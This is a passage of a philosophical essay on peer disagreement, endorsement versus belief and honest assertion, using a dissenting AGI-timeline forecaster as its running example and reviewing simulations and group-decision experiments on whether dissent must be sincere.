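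Fleisher agrees that some controversial beliefs are rational. For example, he thinks he knows that factory farming is wrong, because he is far surer that the animals suffer than of any abstract philosophical theory, and because people's pleasure in eating meat helps explain why they disagree. He now also allows that someone can both believe and endorse the same claim. But when the evidence for a theory is too weak for belief, he thinks humility requires low confidence in it. A scientist can still show courage by risking her career on the theory, though since the evidence is against her, only extrinsic reasons can make the risk worth taking. His example is Marshall and Warren, who pursued the bacterial theory of ulcers against the consensus.

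This seems a good defense of the dissenter. She would be spineless if she dropped her argument because colleagues laughed at it, but saying 51% when someone asks what she believes isn't cowardly. Whether it is honest for her to assert the long timeline at all is a separate question.

### Whether endorsement would turn into belief

A more serious problem is that she may not stay at 51%. Fleisher says that liking a theory, or having invented it, can be a good reason to endorse it because it makes a person a better advocate, but that it would be irrational to let the same motives affect one's beliefs. He is saying that people ought to keep the two attitudes apart, and he offers no evidence that they can. In the experiments with law students and debaters, having to argue for a side shifted people's beliefs towards it. An endorser must defend her claim and, Fleisher says, wants it to turn out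 true, so she may well be at greater risk of this shift than someone who only uses the claim as a premise.

The drift would also reinforce itself. With the utilities in the table, the value of endorsing the long timeline is 3 + 12p, where p is her credence in it. If a year of advocacy increased her credence from 49% to 70% without new evidence, the value would rise from 8.88 to 11.4. She would feel surer that she had picked the right side, and might not notice that her confidence came from her own arguing.

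Requiring people to believe what they defend would probably make this worse. Fleisher discusses the proposal that philosophers should publish only claims they believe, and suspects it would give them a motive to form beliefs they shouldn't hold. A forecaster who had to believe a 15% forecast before publishing her analysis would have the same motive. Endorsement at least lets her admit that her own estimate is 51%, so a colleague can notice if it starts to fall for no good reason.

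### What other theories would ask of her

Several philosophers have proposed attitudes that could serve some of the same purposes as endorsement, and they disagree about how likely a person must think her own view is. Goldberg's *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement* concerns disagreements between peers that extend to many related questions, attract a following on each side and persist despite long argument. The disagreement about AGI timelines fits this description fairly well. Goldberg thinks that belief is unreasonable in such cases but that people can still *speculate*. Someone who speculates thinks a claim is more likely than not, while admitting that the evidence isn't strong enough for belief. She can regard her view as defensible and commit herself to defending it, which Goldberg elsewhere calls championing.

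The dissenter gives the long timeline a 49% chance, just below Goldberg's threshold. If she and her four colleagues all gave a 51% chance to the AI arriving before 2029, all five could speculate that it will, and nobody would be left to advocate the long timeline. In a footnote, Goldberg wonders whether someone might reasonably defend a "long shot". He doubts that doing so is irrational, but finds it slightly perverse unless the person thinks her view will eventually turn out to have the better support.

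Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, points out that the threshold creates a problem whenever there are more than two options. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s, a 30% chance of arriving earlier and a 30% chance of arriving later. She favours the 2030s, but she can't speculate that AGI will arrive then, because by her own estimate it probably won't.

Barnett proposes that a person's view should be her *inclination*, which is much the same as what forecasters call her own impression. The dissenter's inclination is still 15%, so Barnett would count her as a sincere defender of long timelines even though she would bet slightly the other way. But she can't keep that inclination by refusing to listen. *Six Roles for Inclination* explains that if a colleague's disagreement prompts someone to check her work and she finds a mistake, her inclination should change,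 because she can now see the problem for herself.

Barnett supports the proposal with a made-up logic contest. Each of five team members works on a problem alone, and the team submits the majority's answer. Vi is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their errors are independent. The team is right 90% of the time if everyone copies Vi, but about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer. So a member can help the team by voting for an answer she thinks is probably wrong.

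Holding out doesn't always matter. If only one player copies Vi, the team's chance of success stays at 92.8%. If two players copy her, it drops to 90%, because Vi then controls three of the five votes. So a lone forecaster who defers to the best-informed member of her group may do the group no harm, but several who do so can harm it a good deal.

Pooling inclinations also avoids the double counting that deference can cause. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a patient who sees two equally good doctors with opposite diagnoses. After they talk, one becomes undecided and the other keeps the original diagnosis. If the patient simply combines their final opinions, the stubborn doctor's judgement counts twice.

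*Hypothesis*, as Palmira (2018) describes it in *Inquiry and The Doxastic Attitudes*, is also an inclination towards one answer to an open question. Palmira distinguishes it from belief, credence, suspended judgement and acceptance, and suggests that it can explain how a group benefits from the diversity that Kitcher described. In *Rational hypothesis*, Palmira argues that people can let such an attitude direct their inquiry when the evidence doesn't support believing the answer. In *The rational inquirer*, Palmira adds that a person who discovers that a peer disagrees has to double-check her conclusion, but may keep it as a hypothesis in the meantime. So the dissenter would have to recheck her estimates of computing power, and could let the 15% guide what she checks and studies next.

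Under all of these theories except Goldberg's, she could probably keep working for the long timeline. The theories differ on a colleague whose own analysis gives 60%, but who volunteers to defend the long timeline because nobody else will. Fleisher can approve, since Ellie did much the same. Barnett would compare the volunteer to someone defending an assigned view in a debate, because the long timeline doesn't seem right to the volunteer when he looks at the evidence. Fleisher treats inclination as one reason among others for choosing what to endorse. An advocate who finds a view plausible is likely to work harder and notice evidence for it, so the group should usually prefer the dissenter to the volunteer, though the volunteer may be the only advocate available.

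### When conciliationism is the disputed theory

Endorsement may also help answer the objection that strong modesty defeats itself because few experts accept it. Conciliationism, the general view that people should move toward their peers' opinions when they disagree, faces the same problem. Fleisher imagines Connie, an epistemologist who defends conciliationism and then meets several peers who think people should hold firm. If she follows her own theory, she has to lower her confidence in it, perhaps to below 50%.

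One version of the objection is that Connie is no longer justified in believing conciliationism, so she has to give it up. Fleisher answers that this follows only if a person must give up every theory she isn't justified in believing. Connie can endorse conciliationism without believing it, because it can still inspire useful work and needs defenders.

Another version of the objection is that conciliationism gives contradictory advice. It makes Connie more confident in the opposing view, which recommends keeping her original confidence, so she seems to have to both lower her confidence and leave it unchanged. Fleisher replies that conciliationism doesn't recommend following whichever theory one finds most probable. That is an additional principle, which he rejects because researchers who followed it would drop their theories too quickly.

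*Six Roles for Inclination* calls this defence "fairly limited" because it shows only that people can consistently accept conciliationism for the purposes of inquiry. The paper's blunter reply is that the objection is an argument from popularity. Philosophers don't refute a theory of free will by counting its opponents, and they shouldn't refute conciliationism that way either. This reply defends conciliationism as a philosophical view, but it doesn't help Connie decide how confident to be.

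Connie still has to decide how to respond to disagreement outside philosophy. Suppose she and a friend are splitting a restaurant bill, and she calculates her share as $43 while the friend calculates it as $45. Fleisher argues that she has a reason to become less sure of $43, because one of them has made a mistake and she has no grounds for thinking it was her friend. This reason comes from the case itself, so she can recognize it without believing conciliationism or relying on an endorsement, which Fleisher says shouldn't govern everyday life. Similarly, a person who doubts utilitarianism still has a reason to buy someone apples instead of oranges if the recipient would enjoy them more.

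The dissenter can use this reply too. She doesn't need a general theory of disagreement to see that she should move towards her four colleagues, though the details of her case don't determine exactly how far.

Fleisher also suggests that researchers should follow the rules of a theory they endorse while doing research, provided that the consequences stay mostly within the field. Connie would then have one set of credences in her research and possibly another outside it. A forecaster would find that hard to manage. If she endorsed a method that discounts what AI company staff say about their own productivity, she might arrive at 15% in her research while her credence for every other purpose was 51%. AGI forecasts also fit Fleisher's condition less well than entomology does, because people outside the field read them in order to act on them, while a dispute about moths has little effect on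 anyone but entomologists.

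## Whether the group's benefit depends on sincere belief

If the dissenter's colleagues would learn as much from her whether she believed 15% or 51%, they lose nothing when she changes her mind, provided she keeps testing the bottleneck claim and arguing for a long timeline. But if they learn more from a sincere believer, her conciliating leaves them worse off, even if it is rational for her. Premise 2 of the argument for holding firm is that people develop and defend a view properly only while they believe it. Researchers have tested parts of this empirical claim with computer simulations and small-group experiments.

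Her belief could affect what she chooses to study and, as Magnus suspects, how hard she works at it. Her colleagues might also take her more seriously if they think she believes what she is arguing, whether or not she does. The simulations are about the choice of what to study, and the experiments are mostly about how listeners react. There is much less evidence about effort.

### Speed against accuracy

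The philosopher Igor Douven published an influential simulation in 2010, which Douven and Kelp (2011) describe in *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics*. A group of simulated scientists is trying to find a number between 0 and 1. For forecasters, this might be a measure of how far the speed of AI research depends on labour rather than computing power. In each round, every scientist receives a slightly inaccurate measurement of the number and forms a new opinion:

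new opinion = α × (average of the opinions she counts) + (1 − α) × (new measurement)

Steadfast scientists count only their own previous opinion, with α set to 0.5. Conciliatory scientists also count any opinions within 0.1 of their own, with α set to 0.9. The steadfast scientists get moderately close to the truth quickly but never get much closer. The conciliatory ones take longer and end up more accurate. Douven concluded that there is no general answer to how peers should respond to disagreement, since sometimes speed matters more and sometimes accuracy does.

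In the equation, steadfast scientists approach the truth faster because they give new data more weight. A steadfast scientist who starts 0.4 away from the truth halves the gap in each round, apart from measurement error, so after five rounds it is about 0.01. A conciliatory scientist closes only a tenth of the gap in each round and needs about 33 rounds to get equally close. But she would be just as slow if she ignored her colleagues and still gave each new measurement a weight of only 0.1, and giving new data so little weight isn't part of conciliating.

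In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025) make and test this criticism. When they set α at 0.5 for everyone, the conciliatory scientists were at least as accurate as the steadfast ones, and speed depended mainly on α. They also object that Douven's scientists overreact to the latest measurement. A steadfast scientist who starts at 0.5 and receives measurements of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 ends up at 0.7, although the four measurements average 0.6. When Justin and colleagues let the scientists remember past measurements and used a more realistic kind of error, the difference in accuracy between the two groups shrank.

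Even without these problems, Douven's simulation couldn't settle whether dissenters need to be sincere. All his scientists receive the same kind of measurement in every round, whatever they believe, so a scientist who holds firm never studies anything her colleagues neglect. A related result suggests that the research may matter more than the beliefs. Douven and Kelp report that in the model Douven adapted, which assumes accurate measurements, a single scientist receiving data can be enough. Under fairly weak conditions, the others eventually reach the truth by averaging their opinions with those of people near them.

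### Methods that would fail a lone scientist

Some philosophers think a community can succeed *because* its members are irrational. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue more generally that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. If so, good advice for a lone scientist may be bad advice for a community, and vice versa.

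In their model, scientists repeatedly choose between actions, such as running experiments designed to support one theory or another. Each action has some chance of producing a valuable result. Each scientist sees her own results and those of her immediate colleagues, and follows a method, a rule for choosing her next action based on everything she has seen so far. One possible method is to repeat the same action forever, whatever the results. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues judge methods by four criteria of rationality and find that some versions of the thesis are true and others false. Two of their theorems suggest that it may be fine for every member of a community to use a method that would be irrational for a scientist working alone.

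Suppose a forecaster resolves to study computing bottlenecks whatever she finds. If she worked alone, she would never learn whether models based on recent trends did better. In a group where other people work on those models, they can all read each other's results.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues specify that an action in their model is observable, not a psychological state. A forecaster can follow the rule "always study bottlenecks" whether her credence in the bottleneck claim is 90% or 10%. So the theorems support stubbornness in research, but they don't address whether the researcher should be stubborn in her opinions.

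In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) argue that we should be sceptical of explaining real groups' success by their members' irrationality. If the members were making mistakes, it would be quite a coincidence for those mistakes to keep helping the group. They think researchers should first look for a sense in which the members are behaving reasonably.

Their main example is the information cascade, in which people act one after another and see what earlier people did but not why. Suppose 25 forecasters announce in turn whether AI will replace the best human researchers before 2029. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first two say that it will. The third has evidence that it won't, but she can infer that the first two had evidence that it will, so she should be 70% confident that it will. If she announces what she now thinks most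 likely, the group never learns what her evidence was, and everyone after her is in the same position. When forecasters behave like this (and go by their own evidence in a tie), the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If they all announced what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

In practice, many people don't follow the crowd in such situations, and their groups benefit. Rich and Liu suggest treating these people as cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than as irrational, which is the usual view. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each person does better by looking after herself, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. On their view, someone who sticks to her own evidence gives up a little accuracy to help the people after her.

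The third forecaster doesn't have to give up accuracy. She can believe there is a 70% chance the AI will arrive in time and still say that her own evidence points the other way. The group needs her evidence, which it gets from her own impression.

### Two nearly identical options

Justin and colleagues built their simulation to keep beliefs separate from choices about research. The simulated scientists have two options to test, which could stand for two methods or two medical treatments. One succeeds 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, but the scientists don't know this. In every round, each scientist chooses an option, tests it 1,000 times and shares the results with the group. Groups have 3 to 12 members, each simulation lasts 10,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for every combination of settings. A group succeeds if all its members are testing the better option at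 the end.

The options are so similar that luck can easily mislead a group. To measure the difference between them with a standard error half as large as the difference, the group would have to test each option about two million times. Ten scientists who split their effort evenly would need 400 rounds to do this.

After updating on the shared results, the scientists tell one another how often they think each option succeeds. Steadfast scientists ignore these estimates. One type of conciliatory scientist adopts the group's average. Another keeps her estimate but becomes more willing to revise it, as if she had based it on fewer tests. For example, 5 successes in 10 tests and 500 in 1,000 both suggest a rate of 50%, but further results would change the first estimate much more.

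Justin and colleagues combined these responses with different rules for choosing what to test. Under the simplest rule, where scientists always test the option they currently think is better, conciliatory groups did significantly worse than steadfast ones. If an unlucky run of results made the worse option look better, the whole group switched to it and stopped collecting data on the other, so its members were unlikely to discover their mistake. Steadfast scientists were more likely to disagree about which option was better, so some kept testing the one the others had dropped. The groups that averaged their estimates also settled on an answer faster but less accurately, the reverse of Douven's result.

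Under the second rule, a scientist has a 1 in 200 chance in each round of testing the option she thinks is worse. This was enough for conciliatory and steadfast groups to do equally well. Even such rare exploration produces a lot of evidence, because a group of ten that favoured the wrong option for the whole simulation would still test the better one about 500,000 times. The problem didn't become trivial, since groups of most sizes still failed occasionally.

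Under the third rule, scientists keep testing their current option until the other has looked better for a set number of rounds. With a delay of 10 rounds, both kinds of group did better than under the simplest rule, but steadfast groups still outperformed conciliatory ones. With a delay of 50 rounds, ten-member groups succeeded 93.1% of the time if they were conciliatory and 95.7% if they were steadfast. This gap of 2.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it is probably real but small. It shrank further with longer delays.

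A scientist who explores or delays switching is working on an option she thinks is worse, much as the dissenter would be if she studied bottlenecks while giving the claim a credence of 40%. So in this simulation, a group can get most or all of the benefit of steadfast belief from members who pursue an option without believing it is best. Beliefs make a large difference only when scientists always study whatever they think is best. A group of forecasters who all worked that way would have some reason to regret the dissenter's conciliating, but if one of them agreed to study the neglected view, the group would do about as well as if she had held firm.

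Justin and colleagues suggest that their steadfast scientists can be seen as individually irrational but more successful as a group. Rich and Liu's advice seems useful here too. The steadfast groups did better under the simplest rule because their members tested different things, and people can reasonably agree to do that without misjudging the evidence.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulated scientists run 1,000 tests in every round whether or not they expect to succeed, but real researchers get bored and discouraged. Douven and Kelp suggest in a note that ignoring contrary evidence might help keep a scientist motivated. They mention chemists who followed William Prout's ideas about atomic weights despite many contrary observations. These chemists developed important new techniques while trying to blame the observations on experimental error. Their persistence was useful, but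 the example doesn't show whether they persisted because they were convinced or because they thought the idea was worth the effort.

If belief does make people work harder, the size of the effect matters. Suppose someone who doubts the bottleneck claim gets through 70% as much work on it in a year as a believer would. The group then loses 30% of a year's research on bottlenecks. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than if nobody worked on them. Her doubts may also keep her from spending months on tests that could only confirm the claim.

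The simulations also leave out persuasion. The simulated scientists exchange numbers and accept one another's data at once, so nobody has to defend an unpopular analysis or notice a flaw in someone else's. For forecasters, much of the benefit of dissent probably comes from defending and criticizing analyses, since the evidence is public and they disagree about how to interpret it. De Langhe (2013), in *Peer disagreement under multiple epistemic systems*, extended Douven's type of model to groups whose members process evidence in different ways, and found that splitting the difference was suboptimal in such groups. These groups are more like a mix of forecasters who trust trends and forecasters who look for bottlenecks. But like Douven's result, De Langhe's compares ways of forming opinions and doesn't show what would happen if people conciliated but kept using their different methods.

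AGI forecasts are also hard to test repeatedly. The scientists in *The Mix Matters* can test an option millions of times, and its success rate never changes. Forecasters can observe only once whether AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives before 2029. They can test smaller questions more often, such as whether companies with more computing power speed up more, but each company provides only a few data points a year, and the companies keep changing. With so little data, a group could stay wrong for a long time even if it divided its work perfectly.

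For the same reason, the 1 in 200 figure doesn't apply to forecasting. In the simulation, a single round of tests produces 1,000 useful results. A forecaster who spent 1 in 200 of her working days on bottlenecks, or about one day a year, would hardly have time to find the data, and she might need months to learn anything. Justin and colleagues note that exploring is cheap in some fields, such as cognitive psychology, and prohibitively expensive in parts of physics. In medicine it can be unethical, because doctors may have to give patients a treatment they think is much worse.

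Holding firm can also harm a group whose members already share little with each other. Douven and Kelp describe simulations by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who share everything and have open minds are vulnerable to misleading results. The group does better if its members either share less or start with stubborn opinions, but it usually does badly if they do both, because they may never hear enough to change their minds. A forecaster who rarely reads people outside her own circle may therefore have less reason to be stubborn than one who reads everybody.

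Pesonen points out that nobody has calibrated or validated current models of scientific communities against data, although recommendations on organising science usually depend on predictions. *The Mix Matters* convincingly demonstrates that beliefs and research choices can have separate effects, but a real group of five forecasters can't use it to work out how much they would lose if their dissenter moved to 51%.

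### Dissenters with a script

The best-known evidence that sincerity matters comes from the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who compared "authentic" dissenters with devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the majority. She describes two of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, groups of four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for the pain and suffering of someone in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that went up in steps of $75,000. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then learned that two others agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the remaining member also agreed, sincerely argued for a high figure, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere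 dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position. The devil's advocate seemed to help them convince themselves that they had been right, rather than make them question their view.

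Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer. In one condition the dissenter was authentic. In the others she was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. When the participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more and better ones than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. What people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion made no difference.

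These results seem to support Premise 2, but the dissenters' actual beliefs played no part in them. In the first experiment, the comments were preprogrammed. In the second, every dissenter, including the "authentic" one, was an accomplice of the experimenters, typing comments from the same script. The participants benefited from a dissenter who *appeared* sincere, so someone who believed none of the comments could have the same effect as long as nobody found out.

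The devil's advocate who was known to agree with her arguments did no better than the one who was known to disagree with them. She differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue the position. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone differently once they know she is playing a role, partly because they can't persuade her to change her position. If that is right, the problem with devil's advocates is more that answering them seems pointless than that they don't believe what they say.

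Nemeth has also described a kind of dissent that she thinks works even when the dissenters don't believe it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she discusses an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock to buy, spend several days writing a case against the decision and then must answer questions about it. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". The example is one company's practice, not an experiment, and the benefit she describes is to the thinking of the staff who write the case. But it suggests she thinks serious work can replace some of what sincerity provides.

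### Groups that really disagreed

Other experiments used people who did disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), studied 201 employees and managers in 67 groups of three. Everyone first chose between alternatives individually. The researchers then formed some groups whose members all preferred the same alternative and others split between a majority and a minority. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

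The researchers measured whether groups mainly looked for information that supported the alternative they already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who learn that a colleague disagrees become less sure of themselves and search more fairly. If so, the group benefited partly because its members conciliated to some degree.

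In a later experiment, *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. They again formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed about how to divide money between two alternatives, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. The tendency was weaker over a series of decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This suggests that a group with a sincere dissenter may still gain from appointing a devil's advocate.

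Older evidence suggests that devil's advocates also help. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. This seems to conflict with the idea that assigned dissent only entrenches the majority, but the studies may have measured different things, since the thoughts a person lists can become more one-sided while her final decision improves. In 2025, a CV published by Grand Valley State University listed a study in preparation on whether assigned and authentic dissent are equally good at producing divergent thinking.

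In the experiments with real disagreement, people's preferences differed before the discussion. The researchers didn't make the minority members hold firm, and some may have changed their minds soon after it began. So these studies are evidence that it helps to bring together people who have reached different conclusions on their own, but much weaker evidence that it helps if those people then hold firm.

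*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, illustrates why early disagreement might be enough to help a group. The study gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four alternatives. No member had enough information to identify the best one, so the group could find it only by pooling what its members knew. Groups made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. In a task like this, a member who prefers the wrong alternative can still help by giving the others a reason to go through everyone's information, and once they have done so, it no longer matters whether she still prefers it.

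### A dissenter who says she isn't convinced

None of these experiments included anyone quite like the dissenter, who endorses the long timeline but admits that her credence is 51% against it. She resembles a devil's advocate who is known to disagree with what she argues, and that condition did badly in Nemeth's second experiment. But nobody assigned her the role. She has spent a year on the analysis, she will have to answer for its mistakes, and her colleagues can persuade her to give it up. If devil's advocates fail because arguing with them is pointless, she may do considerably better.

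Her disagreement is also real. She formed her own impression of 15% before she knew what her colleagues thought, as participants did with their preferences in the experiments by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey. She is sincere when she says that her analysis supports 15%. The experiments are more worrying for a volunteer who defends the long timeline although his own analysis gives 60%. He has no real disagreement to reveal, and his listeners may reasonably wonder whether anyone finds the arguments convincing.

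It is also unclear how well any of these results apply to a community of forecasters. Participants in Nemeth's experiments exchanged short typed comments with people they couldn't see, and she measured their thoughts and the solutions they suggested. Forecasters argue for months, often with people whose past work they know well, and the benefit that matters is more accurate forecasts. A reader with time to check a spreadsheet depends less on the author's apparent conviction than someone who has only a few lines on a screen. But forecasters have far more to read than they can check, and may well skip an analysis that its own author doesn't believe.

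Even if sincerity does make her colleagues pay more attention, an epistemic utilitarian would require the extra benefit to outweigh the 0.13 by which believing 15% worsens her expected Brier score. If each of her four colleagues gained 0.03 from a believer and 0.02 from an open endorser, the believer would be 50% more useful, but the extra benefit to the group would be only 0.04. The experiments didn't measure anything comparable, so they can't show that the effect is large enough.

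An open endorser might also come to believe the view she defends. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) reports two studies in which people who argued against their own opinion persuaded themselves more when defending a minority view than a majority one, though the number and nature of their arguments didn't differ. A lone advocate of long timelines may therefore be especially likely to drift back towards 15%. If her arguments stayed the same, her colleagues would gain little from the change, and her own forecast would get worse.

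Forecasters could separate the two effects of sincerity fairly easily. They could test whether believers do better work by asking people who expect a long timeline and people who don't to write the strongest case for one, then having others judge the cases without knowing who wrote them. They could test whether readers respond to apparent belief by giving everyone the same essay, but telling half of them that its author's credence is 15% and the other half that it is 51%. If the essay concerned questions that resolve within a few months, the organisers could check which readers' forecasts improved more. They would need to tell participants in advance that some details might be invented, or find two real authors who had independently endorsed the same essay with different credences.

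## What a dissenting forecaster may honestly say

Suppose the dissenter has finished an essay arguing that AI able to replace the best human researchers won't arrive before 2029. Her analysis still gives a 15% chance that it will, her credence is still 51%, and she has to decide how much of this to tell her readers. If she prints "15%" under the title without mentioning the 51%, they will think she is much surer than she is, but if she opens with her doubts, some will stop reading.

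Philosophers disagree about whether researchers can honestly assert what they don't believe. They mostly argue about flat statements, such as "the AI won't arrive before 2029", but probabilities need more care.

### Two uses of assertion

Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* starts with the real case of Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford who thinks that people domesticated dogs twice. In 2016 he and his co-authors wrote that genetics and archaeology "reveal" this, and he kept defending the theory in papers and interviews. But when someone asked how confident he was, he said that if he was being bold he would call it 7 out of 10.

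Researchers use assertions for two purposes, and the popular view that people should assert only what they know doesn't account for this. On that view, Larson shouldn't have asserted his theory, since he clearly didn't know it was true, and most researchers working on unsettled questions shouldn't assert theirs either. Fleisher thinks this would rule out a lot of good science.

Fleisher imagines a biologist called Gerry who argues that if a DNA test on fossils gives a certain result, dogs were domesticated twice. She ran the test and got that result, so she concludes that they were. Her colleagues weren't in the laboratory, so they will take her word for the result and use it in their own work. Her assertion of the result has an evidential role, and she needs strong grounds for it. But she expects them to argue about what the result means and how many times dogs were domesticated. Her assertions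 on those questions have an advocacy role, and Fleisher thinks she needs only to endorse them rationally.

Fleisher explains how advocacy works with a model from linguistics. People in a conversation share a stock of claims they all accept for now and a list of questions they are trying to answer. An assertion is a proposal to add an answer to the stock. If Gerry says that dogs were domesticated twice, a colleague who thinks it happened once has to object, or she will end up accepting two contradictory claims. If she objects, she has to give Gerry a reason. So a flat assertion can start a useful argument even if the speaker has doubts.

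This is a good explanation of why researchers talk as they do, but it doesn't show that they have to. Saying "The evidence points to two domestications" would probably have provoked the same colleague. Larson's case is also easier than the dissenter's, since at 7 out of 10 he still thought his theory was probably true, while she gives hers 49%.

The distinction between arguing for a theory and reporting evidence at least keeps the looser standard for the first from applying to the second. Goldberg has suggested that the people in a conversation set its standard for assertion by what they expect of one another. Fleisher objects that if this lowers the standard for theories, it also lowers the standard for laboratory results. Under the distinction, a forecaster may be free to argue boldly about AGI in 2029, but she still has to be careful when she reports how much computing power a company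 bought last year.

### Whether advocacy is insincere

Several critics have objected that someone who asserts a claim presents herself as believing it, so she misrepresents herself if she merely endorses it. Fleisher replies that what a speaker presents herself as thinking depends on what she and her listeners expect of one another. When a philosopher tells a conference that a controversial theory is correct, her listeners aren't supposed to believe it just because she says so. They expect to argue about it, so they take her to be endorsing the theory, and she is sincere if she does endorse it.

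Fleisher argues that this is not a special rule invented to rescue the theory, because sincerity applies to much more than assertion and often has nothing to do with believing what one says. Someone who tells a guest to go home while secretly wanting him to stay is insincere, even if she is certain he will leave. Fleisher concludes that being sincere means cooperating with others without intending to deceive them or misrepresent oneself.

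The reply succeeds if the audience has the expectations Fleisher describes. He says that in a properly working conversation everyone is at least implicitly aware of them. That may be true of philosophers, who have long defended doubtful theories to one another. It is less obviously true of forecasters, who keep score and offer one another bets, and so are used to hearing a claim about the future as a statement of what the speaker thinks. The dissenter can't assume that forecasters will recognise advocacy, but she can tell them, for instance by writing "I'm making the case for a long timeline here, and my own forecast is different."

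If a dissenting forecaster knows that many readers will misunderstand her and she could prevent it with a dozen words, it is a poor excuse for omitting them that she never intended to mislead anyone.

Fleisher also considers what he calls context collapse, when a speaker's words reach people they weren't meant for. He admits that this will cause confusion, but thinks that the benefits of debate outweigh it and that philosophers should help outsiders understand how they talk. This seems right for philosophy, where a stranger loses very little by wrongly thinking that a philosopher believes some theory of knowledge. But a stranger may change careers after wrongly concluding that a forecaster is confident about 2029. Fleisher says that people should go by their beliefs and credences, rather than what they endorse, when they bet, do engineering or advise on public policy.

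### Publishing without belief

A similar dispute concerns what authors may publish. Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues that authors should believe their central claims, including the main thesis and the description of how they gathered their evidence. He reasons that people can't simply choose their beliefs, which tend to follow the evidence, so journals will contain fewer false claims if authors believe what they write. He also thinks readers have to rely on authors' good faith because they can't check everything. He accepts that a few hoaxes may be useful, but thinks a system that tolerated them would soon lose the public's trust.

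Plakias, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, argues that philosophers don't have to believe what they publish. We can condemn someone who publishes a hoax for not doing research, whatever he believes. Readers of a philosophy paper don't need the author's belief as evidence, because the argument is in front of them. Belief isn't always a good sign either, since people who defend a view tend to become convinced of it.

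Plakias is most concerned about authors who lack confidence in themselves. In one example, a graduate student called Rayna is extremely careful but always expects to find a flaw in her work. She publishes a chapter because her adviser suggests it. Critics attack the chapter, and she keeps defending it because her job depends on it, although she has little confidence in its argument. The argument is correct, but nobody would have read it if she had followed a rule against publishing what she didn't believe.

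Fleisher takes a position between these two. He thinks authors may publish advocacy claims without believing them, but must believe their evidential claims. He gives the example of Nelson, who writes an encyclopedia article about papers he mostly hasn't read, and so doesn't believe much of what he says about them. Plakias replies that Nelson's real fault was that he hadn't read the papers. She also points out that the same sentence can be both an advocacy claim and an evidential claim. If an article classifies a historical figure as a moral realist, a student may take this as information while a specialist takes it as a challenge.

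The dissenter may not have to choose a side, because Buckwalter allows authors to publish a doubtful argument if they qualify its conclusion. His example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in 1907 and 1908 that X-rays and gamma rays were made of matter. In private, Bragg apparently thought only that this was the best model available. He hedged some of his published claims accordingly, which Buckwalter takes as a sign that the requirement helped. But Bragg also wrote that the rays were "almost surely" material, which seems stronger than his private view. The dissenter could write that *if* AI research is short of computing power, the chance of arrival before 2029 is about 15%. Buckwalter's rule would allow this because she believes the conditional claim.

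Plakias has two objections to this remedy. The first is that qualified claims get less attention. This is probably true, and it will tempt the dissenter to drop the "if". The second is that a person who doesn't trust her own judgement can't judge how strongly to qualify her claims. This is a problem for Rayna, but not for the dissenter, who has worked out her credence and only has to report it.

She may also have to explain why she has doubts. Sarıhan (2023), in *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe*, thinks that authors can keep quiet about their disbelief if it comes from a general stance unrelated to the particular claim. But if it comes from weaknesses in the evidence, an author who defends the claim unconditionally is withholding something relevant. The dissenter's doubts are hard to classify. They come partly from a general policy of giving weight to her peers'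 opinions, but she follows that policy because their disagreement suggests a mistake in this particular analysis. She should certainly include the conversation in which one colleague told her which step he thought was wrong, since readers can look up the four forecasts but not that conversation.

Readers can have good reason to ask whether a dissenting forecaster believes her own conclusion. Levy (2023) argues that authors' attitudes to their arguments can properly affect how people receive those arguments.

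### Why "15%" is a hard case

When the dissenter writes "I give it 15%", she is reporting her own belief. Readers can argue that 15% is too low, but they have only her word that she believes it. In Fleisher's terms, that makes it an evidential claim, like Gerry's report of the test. So even on Fleisher's permissive account, she shouldn't say it if she believes the probability is 51%. In Fleisher's conference example, he gives his real figure when someone asks what he believes.

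Small changes in wording make a large difference:

| What she writes | What readers will probably conclude | Whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "I give it 15%." | Her credence is 15%. | No |
| "There's a 15% chance." | Her credence is 15%. | No |
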